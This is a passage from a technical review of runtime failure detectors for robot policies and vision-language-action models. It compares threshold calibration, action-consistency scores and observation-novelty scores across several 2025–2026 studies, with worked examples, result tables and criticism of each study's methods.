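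The three rules ran at very different false-alarm rates, so this comparison does not show that per-step thresholds have a better shape. Results were averaged over tolerated false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, with a mean of 5.5%, but the actual rates were 13% for the constant threshold, 16% for the band and 35% for the per-step rule. A builder who can accept a 35% rate could set a band with a = 35%, which would also detect more failures and raise alarms earlier than a band set at a lower rate. Römer and colleagues did not test a band at such a high rate.

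The excess over 5.5% does not contradict the guarantee. Most of the successful test episodes took place under changed conditions, such as blocks of a different size, while the calibration episodes did not. Römer and colleagues also used the same successful episodes to train the score for unfamiliar observations and to calibrate its threshold, though they acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate sets. They suggest that separate sets and more calibration episodes might bring the rates closer to the target.

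The choice of threshold matters more when either score alone can raise the alarm. In that version of the monitor, 5% of successful episodes ran without an alarm under the per-step rule, 18% under the band and 43% under the constant threshold. Römer and colleagues recommend the constant threshold for this version.

Römer and colleagues also chose the best threshold type for each of seven monitors, including earlier methods. The constant threshold performed best for four and the per-step rule for three. The band was best for none, not even for the observation score that Xu and colleagues had found most reliable when they paired it with a band. Römer and colleagues chose both the threshold type and the number of steps over which to sum each score by headline performance on the test tasks, so small differences between threshold types may be due to chance. Together, the two papers give little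 reason to prefer a band for every score.

### Episodes that run fast or slow

A band compares the score at each step with the scores of earlier successes at the same step. This works only if successful episodes reach each part of the task at about the same time. Römer and colleagues give the example of a robot that grasps an object on its second attempt. Everything after the first attempt happens later than it did in the earlier successes, although the robot may finish the task normally.

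In the three-step example, suppose the robot hesitates for one step and then grasps successfully, with scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The threshold at the third step is 0.4 because the earlier robots were already lifting by then, so the late grasp triggers a false alarm, which the constant threshold of 0.9 avoids.

If hesitation was already common during calibration, the guarantee still holds, but the detector misses more failures. Replacing episode 4 with the hesitant episode would double h to 4 and raise the thresholds to 0.6, 1.4 and 0.6. A failure whose score reaches 0.5 while lifting would have triggered an alarm with the first band but not with this one. If hesitation becomes common only after calibration, the episodes are no longer exchangeable, and the false alarm rate can exceed the chosen rate.

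Episodes also differ in length, and a band has no natural value after the calibration episodes have ended. Römer and colleagues note that the builder may have to pad the shorter episodes. Rolland and colleagues hold the band's last value constant for any test episode that runs longer. The guarantee still holds if the builder fixes such a rule in advance and applies it to both calibration and new episodes. But the late part of the band may then reflect robots that have already finished, or the few successes that were slow. This could matter for the can task, which took 116 steps on average, while the band's average alarm came at step 306.

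A constant threshold on an episode's highest score can be calibrated on successful episodes of any length without padding, and it treats a peak the same way whenever it occurs. Two detectors from 2026 use constant thresholds for these reasons. Seligmann and colleagues reject time-varying thresholds because episode lengths vary greatly in some of their tasks, such as the one with a drawer.

Lee and Har (2026) argue for a constant threshold in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They calibrated on 50 successes from each suite of the LIBERO benchmark, then moved objects, changed the surroundings or altered the objects' appearance. Because such changes can make a policy work faster or slower, they considered step-by-step comparison with the calibration episodes unreliable. They did not test a time-varying band on the same episodes,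 so they did not measure whether the constant threshold performs better.

A constant threshold does not help if the score itself rises under new conditions, as Sentinel's image-comparison baseline did with boxes of new sizes.

The score can also allow for differences in timing, whether the threshold is constant or changes during the episode. One of Rolland and colleagues' scores measures how far each tracked object is from the nearest path it took in the demonstrations, regardless of when it was there. The score also ignores stretches in which the object does not move, so a pause adds nothing to the distance. They still set the threshold with a time-varying band.

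## Failure scores from inconsistent or scattered actions

Some failure scores use only the policy's output, on the idea that a failing policy keeps changing its planned actions. Suppose a policy predicts a chunk of 16 actions and executes the first four before predicting again. The other 12 make sense only if the robot and the objects end up roughly where the training data would suggest. If they do, the next chunk should continue with similar actions. If the gripper has missed the object, the new observation does not fit the old plan, and the next chunk will probably differ. Agia and colleagues based Sentinel's action score on this hypothesis.

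### Comparing whole batches of plans

The score, called STAC for "statistical temporal action consistency", is the running total of distances between successive batches of sampled chunks. Each distance, usually the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares only the steps that both batches cover. Each batch holds 32 or 256 chunks, depending on the task.

MMD starts from a similarity between two action sequences x and y,

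κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/β),

which is 1 for identical sequences and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth β sets how close two sequences must be to count as similar. The distance between the batches is

(average κ within the old batch) + (average κ within the new batch) − 2 × (average κ between the batches).

If both batches come from the same distribution, a sequence is about as similar to those in the other batch as to those in its own, and the result is close to zero. (Strictly, this formula gives the square of the MMD.)

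The obstacle that a robot can pass on either side shows why the monitor needs whole batches. In this example, −1 stands for a plan that passes on the left and +1 for one that passes on the right. We assume β = 1 and large batches.

| Old batch, then new batch | Squared distance between one old and one new sample | Variance of the new batch | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided: half left and half right both times | 0 or 4 | 1 | 0 |
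| Switch: all left, then all right | 4 | 0 | 1.96 |
| Commitment: half and half, then all left | 0 or 4 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Steady: all left both times | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MMD gets both cases right. In the first row, nothing has changed and both routes work, but two single samples disagree half the time and the variance is at its highest. In the second row, the robot is about to swerve, but the variance is zero.

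Agia and colleagues prefer the running total to the latest distance because the total also catches a policy that is slightly less consistent than usual throughout the episode.

### Sentinel's tests

In PushT, a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a matching outline and can approach it from several directions. Agia and colleagues changed the block's size and proportions to cause failures. The failed runs often ended with the T partly over the outline but turned the wrong way. STAC was the only score with a balanced accuracy above 90%. The variance of the sampled chunks did worse because plans can be widely scattered in both successes and failures.

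STAC's detection rate depended on how often the policy planned. It detected 95% of failures when the policy executed eight actions between plans, 78% with four, and 61% with two. Agia and colleagues explain that little changes in the scene within two steps, so successive batches look alike even in a failing episode.

In Close Box, two simulated arms fold down the three lids of a box. The table combines boxes of familiar and unfamiliar sizes.

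| Score | Failures detected | Successes without an alarm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC with MMD | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Denoising loss | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| Nearest sample | 100% | 77% | 85% |
| Variance of samples | 26% | 96% | 72% |

The nearest-sample score measures the distance from the previous plan to the closest chunk in the new batch. It should handle tasks with two routes, since at least one new sample should follow the same route as the previous plan. But chunks that cover many steps and two arms rarely match closely, and on boxes of unfamiliar sizes this score interrupted 73% of successful episodes. The denoising loss measures how badly the policy's network predicts noise added to the policy's own sampled actions. It came within two points of STAC on Close Box but not on PushT, perhaps because Close Box has fewer equally good routes. STAC therefore has a clear advantage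 only on PushT, where plans vary most.

The ranking was the same on a real robot pushing a chair, but that test had only ten failures. STAC detected eight of them, the nearest-sample score seven and the variance six.

### When a change of plan is legitimate

Römer and colleagues object that STAC also reacts when a policy settles on one of several good options. In the commitment row of the table, the robot could go either way at first, but once it has moved slightly left, every sample goes left. The MMD is 0.49 although nothing is wrong, and four such choices add up to the same total as one full switch. Successful calibration episodes contain these choices too, so the threshold rises to allow for them. The resulting errors are therefore mostly missed failures rather than false alarms.

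Their alternative, action-chunk entropy, measures how tightly the plans in a single batch cluster. Two tight clusters can indicate two good routes, while plans spread out without clusters suggest that the policy has no clear route. Variance cannot distinguish these cases because it also grows with the distance between clusters.

Exact entropy requires the probability of each chunk, which diffusion and flow-matching policies do not provide, so Römer and colleagues estimate it by counting. Before deployment, the builder finds the range of each action coordinate in the calibration episodes and sets a bin width as a fixed fraction of that range. At run time, the monitor takes each future step in the chunk separately and divides the space that the samples cover into cells of that width. If a share p_c of the samples falls in cell c, the entropy of that step is

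−Σ p_c log₂ p_c.

The score sums this over all steps in the chunk, then over a sliding window of recent plans. Römer and colleagues apply it to the gripper's predicted positions, because scattered joint velocities do not necessarily mean that the robot's path is uncertain.

For example, with bins 1/8 wide, the undecided batch at −1 and +1 is split equally between two bins, so it has an entropy of 1 bit and a variance of 1. A batch spread evenly from −0.5 to +0.5 fills eight bins, so it has a higher entropy of 3 bits but a variance of only 0.08.

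Taking the steps separately keeps the number of cells small enough for a batch of about 30 samples, but it ignores how the steps within a plan relate to each other. A batch in which every plan keeps to one side can therefore have the same entropy as a batch in which every plan zigzags. Entropy also misses the switch from all left to all right, because the plans within each batch are tightly clustered. Each score can detect failures that the other misses.

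Römer and colleagues compared the two on five tasks. The last two used real robots, with 20 test episodes each.

| Task | STAC: failures detected | STAC: false alarms | Entropy: failures detected | Entropy: false alarms | Balanced accuracy, STAC → entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 9% | 14% | 76% | 46% | 0.48 → 0.65 |
| Stacking blocks | 35% | 4% | 84% | 39% | 0.66 → 0.73 |
| PushT | 49% | 7% | 99% | 57% | 0.71 → 0.71 |
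| Folding a rope into a pretzel | 69% | 36% | 100% | 36% | 0.67 → 0.82 |
| Pushing a chair | 100% | 25% | 100% | 40% | 0.88 → 0.80 |
| Average | 52% | 17% | 92% | 44% | 0.68 → 0.74 |

Much of entropy's higher detection rate comes with more false alarms. STAC used a constant threshold, while entropy used the more sensitive per-step rule. The pretzel task is the fairest comparison because the false-alarm rates are equal. Entropy clearly does better there, but the result rests on only ten failures. On PushT, which also has many valid routes, the two tie on balanced accuracy.

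STAC's 0.71 on PushT is surprising, since Römer and colleagues used Sentinel's own PushT episodes, on which STAC had exceeded 0.90. One difference is that they summed the distances over the last 15 plans instead of the whole episode. A whole-episode total also grows with episode length, and failures in PushT are long. Episodes lasted 31 plans on average, with a limit of 38 and a success rate of about 35%. If failures ran to the limit, successes took only about 18 plans, and a timer would have separated the two groups fairly well. Length probably accounts for part of STAC's earlier result, but it cannot account for all of it, because Agia and colleagues also summed the competing scores over the whole episode, and those did worse.

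### A policy that is confident and wrong

Neither score can detect a policy that consistently follows a bad plan. In the last row of the obstacle table, every sample goes left both times, so the MMD and entropy are both 0 whether the left side is open or blocked. The policies that fetched the soup when told to fetch tomato sauce are a likely real example. If all their samples head for the soup, both scores will be as low as in a very good episode.

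Lowering the threshold would not help. Such a failure scores lower than most successes, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also interrupt nearly every successful episode in which the policy hesitated.

Agia and colleagues measured this gap. In their Cover Object task, two simulated arms drape a blanket over a box. When the box was outside the range of positions in the demonstrations, the policy usually let go of the blanket before reaching the box and succeeded only 3% of the time. STAC detected 12% of the failures in this task, and the variance of the samples detected none. In a version of Close Box where most failures were also of this steady kind, STAC detected 65%. Across these two tasks combined, it detected 44% of failures, compared with 99% of the erratic failures in the other version of Close Box.

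This is why Sentinel adds a vision-language model that monitors the robot's progress. Römer and colleagues did not test entropy on Cover Object. Their full detector raises an alarm only if the actions are scattered and the observations are unfamiliar, so it would miss a failure without scattered actions even if the observations were clearly unfamiliar.

### What repeated sampling costs

Agia and colleagues describe STAC's overhead as negligible because a graphics processor can generate the whole batch in parallel. But in tests by Xu and colleagues, STAC with 256 samples took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for a learned score. The Close Box policy plans every 0.8 seconds, so a monitor that takes longer than that either delays the robot or returns its result after the robot has continued acting.

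Smaller batches take less compute, but they still slow large VLAs. Drawing ten samples instead of one slows π0 by a factor of 1.52 and π0-FAST by 2.21.

Small batches also give noisier scores. If a policy is equally likely to go left or right, about a third of ten-sample batches will split 7–3 or more unevenly. Two successive batches can therefore look different even though the policy's distribution has not changed. Agia and colleagues found that tasks with many valid plans needed the larger batches.

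On VLAs, the more elaborate comparison may not be worth this computation. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several measures of disagreement among resampled chunks from π0.5 separated failures from successes on simulated kitchen tasks, using only the first quarter of each episode. On seven tasks, the mean squared difference between samples, which amounts to their variance, had an AUROC of 0.68. Entropy reached 0.61, and MMD reached 0.52, barely better than chance.

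This reverses the order that Agia and colleagues found on PushT. Huang and colleagues suggest that squared differences preserve more information about the actions. MMD does stop growing once two batches are far apart, because the similarity between them cannot fall below zero. The policies also differ, and variance would be less misleading for a VLA whose plans rarely split between routes. On a second set of 24 tasks, the three measures were closer, at 0.61, 0.59 and 0.57, and all were weak.

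### Scores from the chunks a policy already produces

When a policy predicts overlapping action chunks, consecutive chunks can be compared without extra samples. STAC-Single, a simplified version of STAC, measures how much the one chunk generated at each planning step disagrees with the previous one. Huang and colleagues report that it outperformed the multi-sample version in the *SAFE* experiments on VLAs, although the obstacle example suggests that it should often mistake harmless variety for failure.

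Seligmann and colleagues adapt the same comparison in two ways. First, they divide the disagreement by the robot's average speed, because a gap of one centimetre matters more during a slow, precise insertion than during a fast reach. A minimum speed keeps the score from becoming very large when the robot is nearly still. Second, they smooth the score over time, because successful robots also re-plan sometimes, and only persistent re-planning suggests failure. Each new value counts for 10% and the previous smoothed score for 90%, so a single jump adds only a tenth of its size, while a disagreement that lasts seven plans reaches about half its full value. They found this strong smoothing necessary for good detection rates, but it must delay some alarms, and it did not prevent the low detection rate on their Mixer task.

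Consistency between chunks also fails to reveal a robot that has stopped. *FailureSpot* notes that a stuck or idle robot tends to produce small, steady actions, while a policy that has lost control may produce large, erratic ones. Action size is therefore a second signal available from the actions alone, but it is hard to use because both very small and very large actions can indicate failure. *FailureSpot* adds the average action size to the disagreement between chunks and uses the sum as a rough label for training a detector. This sum cannot mark both extremes as failures, because if larger actions raise the label, a frozen robot gets a low one. The method relies on human labels for a small number of episodes to correct such errors.

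ActProbe instead learns which combinations of the two signals predict failure. A recurrent network with about 24,000 parameters, which carries a memory from one step to the next, computes a failure probability from three inputs. The first is the mean squared difference between the overlapping parts of successive chunks. The second is the magnitude of the current chunk, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared values. The third is the time elapsed as a fraction of the episode's limit. An encoding of the written instruction sets the network's initial memory, so the same signals can mean different things in different tasks. The whole calculation takes about 3 milliseconds.

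ActProbe's alarm uses a constant conformal threshold. Unlike STAC and entropy, ActProbe needs recorded failures to train its network. Huang and colleagues used 50 episodes per task, including both successes and failures.

ActProbe was tested on four VLAs. OpenVLA predicts one action at a time, so its successive predictions do not overlap. ActProbe instead uses the difference between consecutive actions, which measures how jerky the motion is rather than whether the plan changed. The other three, π0, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T, predict chunks of actions. On these, ActProbe had a higher AUROC than STAC-Single in all seven comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.15 overall and by at most 0.08 on tasks absent from its training data. Training on failures therefore helps, but much of the signal was already in the simple disagreement between overlapping predictions. In a separate test on π0.5, Römer and colleagues'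 monitor, which needs no failures, came even closer, scoring 0.71 on unseen tasks against ActProbe's 0.72.

These figures may also partly reflect episode length. Huang and colleagues computed them from the first quarter of each episode. If the limit were 400 steps, the first quarter would be 100 steps for a failure that runs out of time, but 50 for a success that takes 200. Any score that rises with time would be higher for the failure, and ActProbe receives the elapsed time as an input. A fairer test would compare all episodes at the same step.

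Huang and colleagues also used ActProbe to speed up GR00T's reinforcement learning by ending simulated attempts early when failure seemed nearly certain. The policy matched the final success rate of the standard procedure in about a third of the simulation steps. Some of that saving may come from a second change, which started a new attempt immediately after each success instead of leaving the simulator idle.

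ActProbe performed poorly on a real robot. Huang and colleagues trained and calibrated it on GR00T in simulation, then applied it to recordings of the same policy on a Unitree humanoid picking up a pear or a milk carton. It gave the right verdict in 11 of 24 trials, compared with one for STAC-Single and five for *SAFE*'s detector. At least 12 of the trials must have had the same outcome, success or failure, so a monitor that always predicted the more common outcome would have been right more often than ActProbe.

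## Failure scores from unfamiliar observations

Scores based on actions miss a policy that steadily follows a bad plan, such as the one that dropped its blanket too early in the Cover Object test. A score based on observations measures how far the current observation is from those in successful episodes, so it needs no recorded failures. It could raise an alarm in the Cover Object episodes even though the plans were steady, because the box was in a position that appeared in no demonstration.

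### Why monitors use the policy's own features

Two camera images of the same good grasp can differ in almost every pixel because the light has changed. Most monitors therefore compare features, the short list of numbers that the policy's image encoder passes to the part of the network that chooses actions. In a block-sorting task from Römer and colleagues, the encoder reduces two images, 55,296 numbers in total, to 128 features. Learning how the features vary together requires estimating 8,256 variances and covariances, while the raw pixels would require about 1.5 billion, from only 50 successful episodes.

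Römer and colleagues also tried their observation score on raw images, and it performed significantly worse. They argue that because the encoder is trained together with the policy, its features leave out details that do not affect the actions. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) cite another problem with images in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*. Models that estimate an image's probability can rate anomalous images as likely, because some of these models learn local pixel patterns instead of what the image shows.

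The drawback is that if the policy's encoder drops a detail that matters, the features look normal and the monitor's score stays low. Xu and colleagues noticed a related problem. Their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

### From features to a score

Let z be the feature vector of the current observation, and z₁, …, z_N the vectors from successful episodes. The simplest score is the *nearest-neighbour distance*,

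min over i of ‖z − z_i‖.

It works for successes of any shape or grouping, but it gives every feature equal weight. The *Mahalanobis distance* instead measures how unusual a change is, given how much the features normally vary:

√[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)],

where μ is the mean of the successful vectors and Σ their covariance matrix. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A change of 1 in the first gives a distance of 1, and the same change in the second gives a distance of 10. Agia and colleagues tried nearest-neighbour scores with one, five and ten neighbours and found the Mahalanobis distance the most stable.

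The Mahalanobis distance can give failures low scores when successes form separate groups. Suppose one feature is −1 when the gripper is open and +1 when it is closed, and both are equally common in successes. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A gripper stuck halfway, at 0, then has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, lower than any success. The nearest-neighbour distance scores the stuck gripper higher, at 1 compared with 0 for successes.

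*PCA with k-means* allows for such groups. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the successful vectors vary most, and k-means sorts the projected vectors into K clusters. The score is the distance to the closest cluster centre,

min over j of ‖Wᵀ(z − μ) − c_j‖,

where the columns of W are the chosen directions and c_j is the centre of cluster j. Xu and colleagues use 64 centres. The projection discards directions in which successes hardly vary, although a change in one of those can be the clearest sign of trouble, as the Mahalanobis example shows.

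*Random network distillation* (RND) uses two networks. The target g has random weights that never change. The builder trains the predictor f to reproduce g's output on successful data, and the score is the remaining error,

‖f(z) − g(z)‖.

The error is usually larger on inputs unlike the training data, but this isn't guaranteed, because a predictor that matched g everywhere would have zero error on every input. Römer and colleagues apply RND to the observation alone, while Xu and colleagues apply it to the observation and planned actions together and square the error.

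Xu and colleagues also introduced a new score, *logpZO*. It uses a flow model like the one in a flow-matching policy, but for observations instead of actions. For each observation vector O from the demonstrations and each draw of Gaussian noise Z, training considers the points on the line between them,

O(s) = O + s(Z − O), with s from 0 to 1,

and teaches a network v to predict Z − O from O(s) and s. Following v from s = 0 to s = 1 carries a new observation to a noise vector Ẑ. The score is ‖Ẑ‖². Gaussian noise has a density proportional to exp(−‖Z‖²/2), so a large score means an improbable noise vector. A sister score, lopO, estimates the probability of the observation itself. That requires integrating the divergence of v along the path, which is hard to estimate with hundreds of features.

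Xu and colleagues' implementation takes the whole path in one step, Ẑ = O + v(O, 0). At s = 0 the network receives O with no noise mixed in, so it has no information about Z, and its best prediction of Z is the average, zero. A perfectly trained network would therefore output −O, and Ẑ would be zero for every familiar observation, instead of a typical noise vector. The one-step score thus measures the network's error in reproducing its input with the sign reversed. Like RND, it works to the extent that this error grows as observations move away from the training data.

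### Nine scores trained on successes

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores in their FAIL-Detect framework. They trained the learned scores on the policy's demonstrations and calibrated the thresholds on its successful episodes.

| Score | Input | The score is high when |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO | observation | the observation maps to an improbable noise vector |
| lopO | observation | the flow model gives the observation a low probability |
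| CFM | observation | the path from observation to noise is curved |
| NatPN | observation | a classifier has little evidence for any of 64 clusters |
| PCA with k-means | observation | the observation is far from every cluster centre |
| RND | observation, actions | the predictor's error is large |
| DER | observation, actions | a model of the actions has high uncertainty from lack of data |
| SPARC | actions | the planned motion is jerky |
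| STAC | actions | successive batches of plans differ |

The simulated tests used the four Robomimic tasks described earlier (Square, Transport, Toolhang and Can), both with the camera in its usual place and with it moved mid-episode. The hardware tests used a station with two Franka arms. In one task, the robot folded a red towel twice and pushed it to a corner of the table. In some trials a person pulled the towel after the first fold, and in others the towel started crumpled next to a blue spatula that wasn't in any demonstration. In the other task, the robot set a fallen cup upright and wiped up the spill, sometimes with an unfamiliar green towel.

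For each setting, Xu and colleagues ranked the scores once by balanced accuracy and once by their weighted accuracy, giving 16 rankings in simulation and 12 on the robot.

| Score | Simulation: first place | Simulation: top three | Robot: first place | Robot: top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 9 | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| RND | 2 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| STAC | 4 | 9 | too slow to test | too slow to test |
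| PCA with k-means | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Learned scores did best overall, and logpZO was the most consistent. Its lead in simulation came mainly from weighted accuracy, while RND did better on balanced accuracy.

When the best failure score was picked for each setting after testing, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. No single monitor achieved these averages. A builder has to choose a score in advance and should expect lower accuracy. The difference could be large on the robot, where the tests were small. For example, the trials in which a person pulled the towel included only five failures, so detecting one more would raise balanced accuracy by ten points.

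A score trained without examples of failure can still detect one, in part because a mistake often creates a scene that no successful episode contains, even if everything looked familiar until then. In examples from Xu and colleagues, the logpZO score jumped when the square slipped out of the gripper, when the two arms dropped the hammer, and when the second fold of the towel failed.

### Success in an unfamiliar scene

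The hardest case for these scores is a scene that is unfamiliar from the start but that the policy can handle. Agia and colleagues tested this in Close Box by changing the size of the box. The policy's success rate fell from 91% to 41%, which still left many successful episodes in unfamiliar scenes. The monitors summed Mahalanobis distances over the episode, using features from the policy's encoder or from a general-purpose image network (CLIP or ResNet).

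| Features | Familiar sizes: failures detected | Familiar sizes: false alarms | New sizes: failures detected | New sizes: false alarms | New sizes: average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's encoder | 25% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 1.6 s |
| CLIP | 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% | 8.2 s |
| ResNet | 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% | 15.5 s |

With new box sizes, all three monitors raised an alarm in every episode, including the successful ones, so their balanced accuracy was 50%. STAC, which uses only the actions, detected 99% of the failures with 7% false alarms.

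The policy's own features did not help here, and they gave the earliest alarms, 1.6 seconds into episodes that could last 24 seconds. An encoder can filter out details that the policy does not use, but the policy needs the size of the box to act correctly. Its features must therefore change with the size whether the policy adapts or fails, and distance alone does not distinguish the two. The test is also harsh, because Agia and colleagues gave the policy 3D point clouds instead of images so that changes in size and position would stand out.

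Distance in feature space did well in Agia and colleagues' PushT test. But RND, logpZO and PCA with k-means reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.55 to 0.58 when Römer and colleagues tried them on the same episodes. The difference may again come from the running total in the first test, which favours long failures.

### Requiring uncertain actions as well

Because of this problem, FIPER, the monitor from Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when observations are unfamiliar and actions are uncertain. It scores observations with RND on the policy's features and actions with action-chunk entropy. If the policy handles a new scene well, its plans should stay tightly clustered, keeping the entropy too low for an alarm. The observation score should also prevent an alarm when plans scatter briefly in a familiar scene.

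Both scores are sums over recent plans, because Römer and colleagues expect a policy to recover from one strange observation more easily than from several in a row. Using only the latest observation and plan greatly increased false alarms. They chose to sum over the last 25 and 50 plans because those sizes gave the best results across the test tasks. Chair-pushing episodes last at most 22 plans, so both sums cover the whole episode.

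The tests used the same five tasks as the comparison of entropy with STAC, and most episodes involved a change, such as a different starting position for the chair. In some pretzel episodes, the experimenters twisted the rope around its own axis, which changed how it bent. The first image did not show this change, which became visible only after the robot laid down one end and the rope sprang back.

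| Task | Test episodes | Balanced accuracy: RND alone | Entropy alone | Both required | Successes without an alarm, entropy alone → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 400 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 54% → 57% |
| Stacking blocks | 800 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 61% → 62% |
| PushT | 300 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 43% → 44% |
| Pretzel | 20 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 64% → 70% |
| Pushing a chair | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 60% → 93% |
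| Average | | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 56% → 65% |

FIPER had the highest average of the seven monitors tested, at 0.78. Among the monitors that used only observations, logpZO averaged 0.69 and PCA with k-means averaged 0.61. PCA with k-means detected 99% of failures but raised false alarms in 76% of successful runs, much like the distances in the Close Box test.

Most of FIPER's advantage over entropy alone comes from the two real-robot tasks, which had 40 test episodes in total. On the chair task, the improvement amounts to three or four successful episodes. Across the 1,500 simulated episodes, the observation score made almost no difference, probably because it was above its threshold most of the time and so could filter out few false alarms. Used alone, RND raised false alarms in 74% of successes when sorting blocks, 58% when stacking them and 69% in PushT. Combining the two scores is a sound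 idea, but the evidence that this observation score adds much is weak.

### How AND and OR affect false alarms

Römer and colleagues also tested a version that raises an alarm when either score passes its threshold. With constant thresholds, this OR rule detected 93% of failures, compared with 59% for the AND rule, and detected them earlier, on average at 20% of the maximum episode length instead of 45%. But it also interrupted 57% of successful episodes, compared with 13%, and balanced accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.68. They suggest the OR rule for robots whose failures could hurt someone or break something expensive.

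The two rules also differ in what they guarantee. As explained earlier, the AND rule keeps the false-alarm rate at or below a, because it raises an alarm only when each score alone would. This holds however the scores depend on each other. The OR rule can double the limit. Let A be the event that the action score passes its threshold at some step of a successful episode, and B the same event for the observation score. Then

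P(OR alarm) = P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B) ≤ 2a.

The dependence between the scores determines where in these ranges the false-alarm rate falls. The table assumes that each score alone has a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%.

| Successes in which each score gives a false alarm | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| The same episodes | at most 5% | 5% |
| Independent of each other | at most 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Never the same episodes | 0% | 10% |

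The AND rule's false alarm rate can therefore fall far below the permitted rate, and the rule then misses more failures. The builder can avoid both problems by calibrating the combination directly. To do this, the builder divides each score by a reference level fixed in advance, then takes the smaller ratio at each step for an AND rule or the larger one for an OR rule. A conformal threshold on the highest value of the resulting single score limits false alarms to a in either case.

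FIPER also weakens its guarantee by setting RND's threshold on the same episodes used to train RND. Training reduces the predictor's error on those episodes, so the threshold is too low and the formal bound for the observation score no longer holds. With an OR rule, the combined bound fails too.

The AND rule requires less, because its proof needs a valid threshold for only one of the two scores. If the entropy threshold is valid, the combined rate stays at or below a, whatever the other threshold is. FIPER's entropy threshold nearly meets this requirement, but its bin widths also depend on the calibration episodes. Neither bound applies to the headline result of 0.78, which used per-step thresholds.

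### Feature distance in vision-language-action models

Seligmann and colleagues adapted the Mahalanobis distance to VLAs that generate actions by flow matching. They take one feature vector for each future action in the chunk from the last layer before the actions. These features depend on the policy's random starting noise as well as on the observation, so the same scene would get a different score on each run. The monitor avoids this by always using the same noise sample and computing the features at the first step of the flow, where pure noise is the normal input.

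After fine-tuning the VLA, the builder passes the training data through it once and computes a mean μ_j and a covariance matrix Σ_j for each position j in the chunk. With f_j as the feature vector at position j, the score is

max over j of (f_j − μ_j)ᵀ (Σ_j + λI)⁻¹ (f_j − μ_j),

where the small constant λ keeps the inverse numerically stable. The full monitor, VLA-FAIL, uses an OR rule: it raises an alarm if either this score or the disagreement between successive chunks passes its threshold.

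The choice of features mattered more than the distance used. On the same fixed-noise features from π0.5, the area under the precision-recall curve averaged 0.72 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.73 for RND and 0.76 for logpZO. With features from random noise and all steps of the flow, RND's result dropped from 0.73 to 0.49. Using one mean and covariance for all positions reduced the Mahalanobis result for π0.5 on the drawer task from 0.69 to 0.43. Seligmann and colleagues prefer the Mahalanobis distance because it needs no extra training. Preparing it took 70 minutes, compared with 153 for RND and 183 for logpZO.

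VLA-FAIL was tested on π0.5 and a smaller VLA, X-VLA, using six real-robot tasks and the LIBERO-Plus benchmark. The table shows the average area under the precision-recall curve.

| Test | Policy | Chunk disagreement | Feature distance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | X-VLA | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| LIBERO-Plus | X-VLA | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
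| LIBERO-Plus | π0.5 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

On these averages, adding the feature distance never improved on chunk disagreement alone. Seligmann and colleagues argue for the combination because each score does well on different tasks. Chunk disagreement works best when a failing robot makes fast, jerky motions. Feature distance tends to detect more failures when the robot repeats the same failed attempt or falls back on a default motion that does not suit the scene, and it often raises alarms earlier. The combination raised X-VLA's result on the drawer task from 0.83 to 0.91, which supports their argument, but it lowered π0.5's result on a kitchen task from 0.99 to 0.74.

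The monitor adds 3 milliseconds of computation to X-VLA's 136 and 1 to π0.5's 77. It can miss failures in which the robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the features and actions may both look normal.

### Unfamiliar motion and unfamiliar object paths

A single observation can look familiar while the scene changes in an unfamiliar way. For example, a block on a slippery table looks normal in any one image but slides too far when pushed. Ward and colleagues detect such cases with a world model, a network that predicts the next observation from recent observations and actions. They built it for two-armed robots and trained it only on normal episodes.

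The model works on compressed images from NVIDIA's Cosmos Tokenizer, a pretrained network, so it has fewer than 600,000 trainable parameters. It predicts a normal distribution for each number in the next compressed image. One failure score is the average standard deviation of these distributions, which is available before the next image arrives. The other is the prediction error, which can be computed only after that image arrives.

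To set the threshold, Ward and colleagues smooth each episode's scores and take the highest value. They then average the thresholds from 32 random halves of the held-out normal episodes. The rank argument applies to a threshold from one calibration set, not an average of 32, so their limit on false alarms is approximate.

They first tested the model on PushT with 1,028 normal training episodes. For the failures, they recoloured the T orange or green, or halved or removed its friction. The model's uncertainty was generally higher in all four cases, so it responded to changes in motion as well as in appearance. But every changed episode counted as a failure and every unchanged one as normal. The test therefore measures how well the score detects change. It doesn't include successes in changed scenes, the kind of episode on which the distance scores failed in Close Box.

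Ward and colleagues also collected recordings of two-armed robots handling cables in data centres, with labelled failures. On that dataset, their monitor detected failures at a 3.8% higher rate than the next-best learned method, which had about twenty times as many trainable parameters.

Rolland and colleagues' Robot-WATCHDOG replaces image features with a graph of the objects in the scene. One of its scores measures how far each tracked object is from the nearest path it took in the demonstrations. A new tablecloth should not affect this score, as long as the tracker still finds the objects. The score does rise when an object takes a new route, even if the route works, so successful but unfamiliar episodes are still a problem, though a narrower one. The monitor also depends on the tracker, and positions alone may not reveal a failure such as a half-wiped spill.

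## Token probabilities and other confidence signals in vision-language-action models

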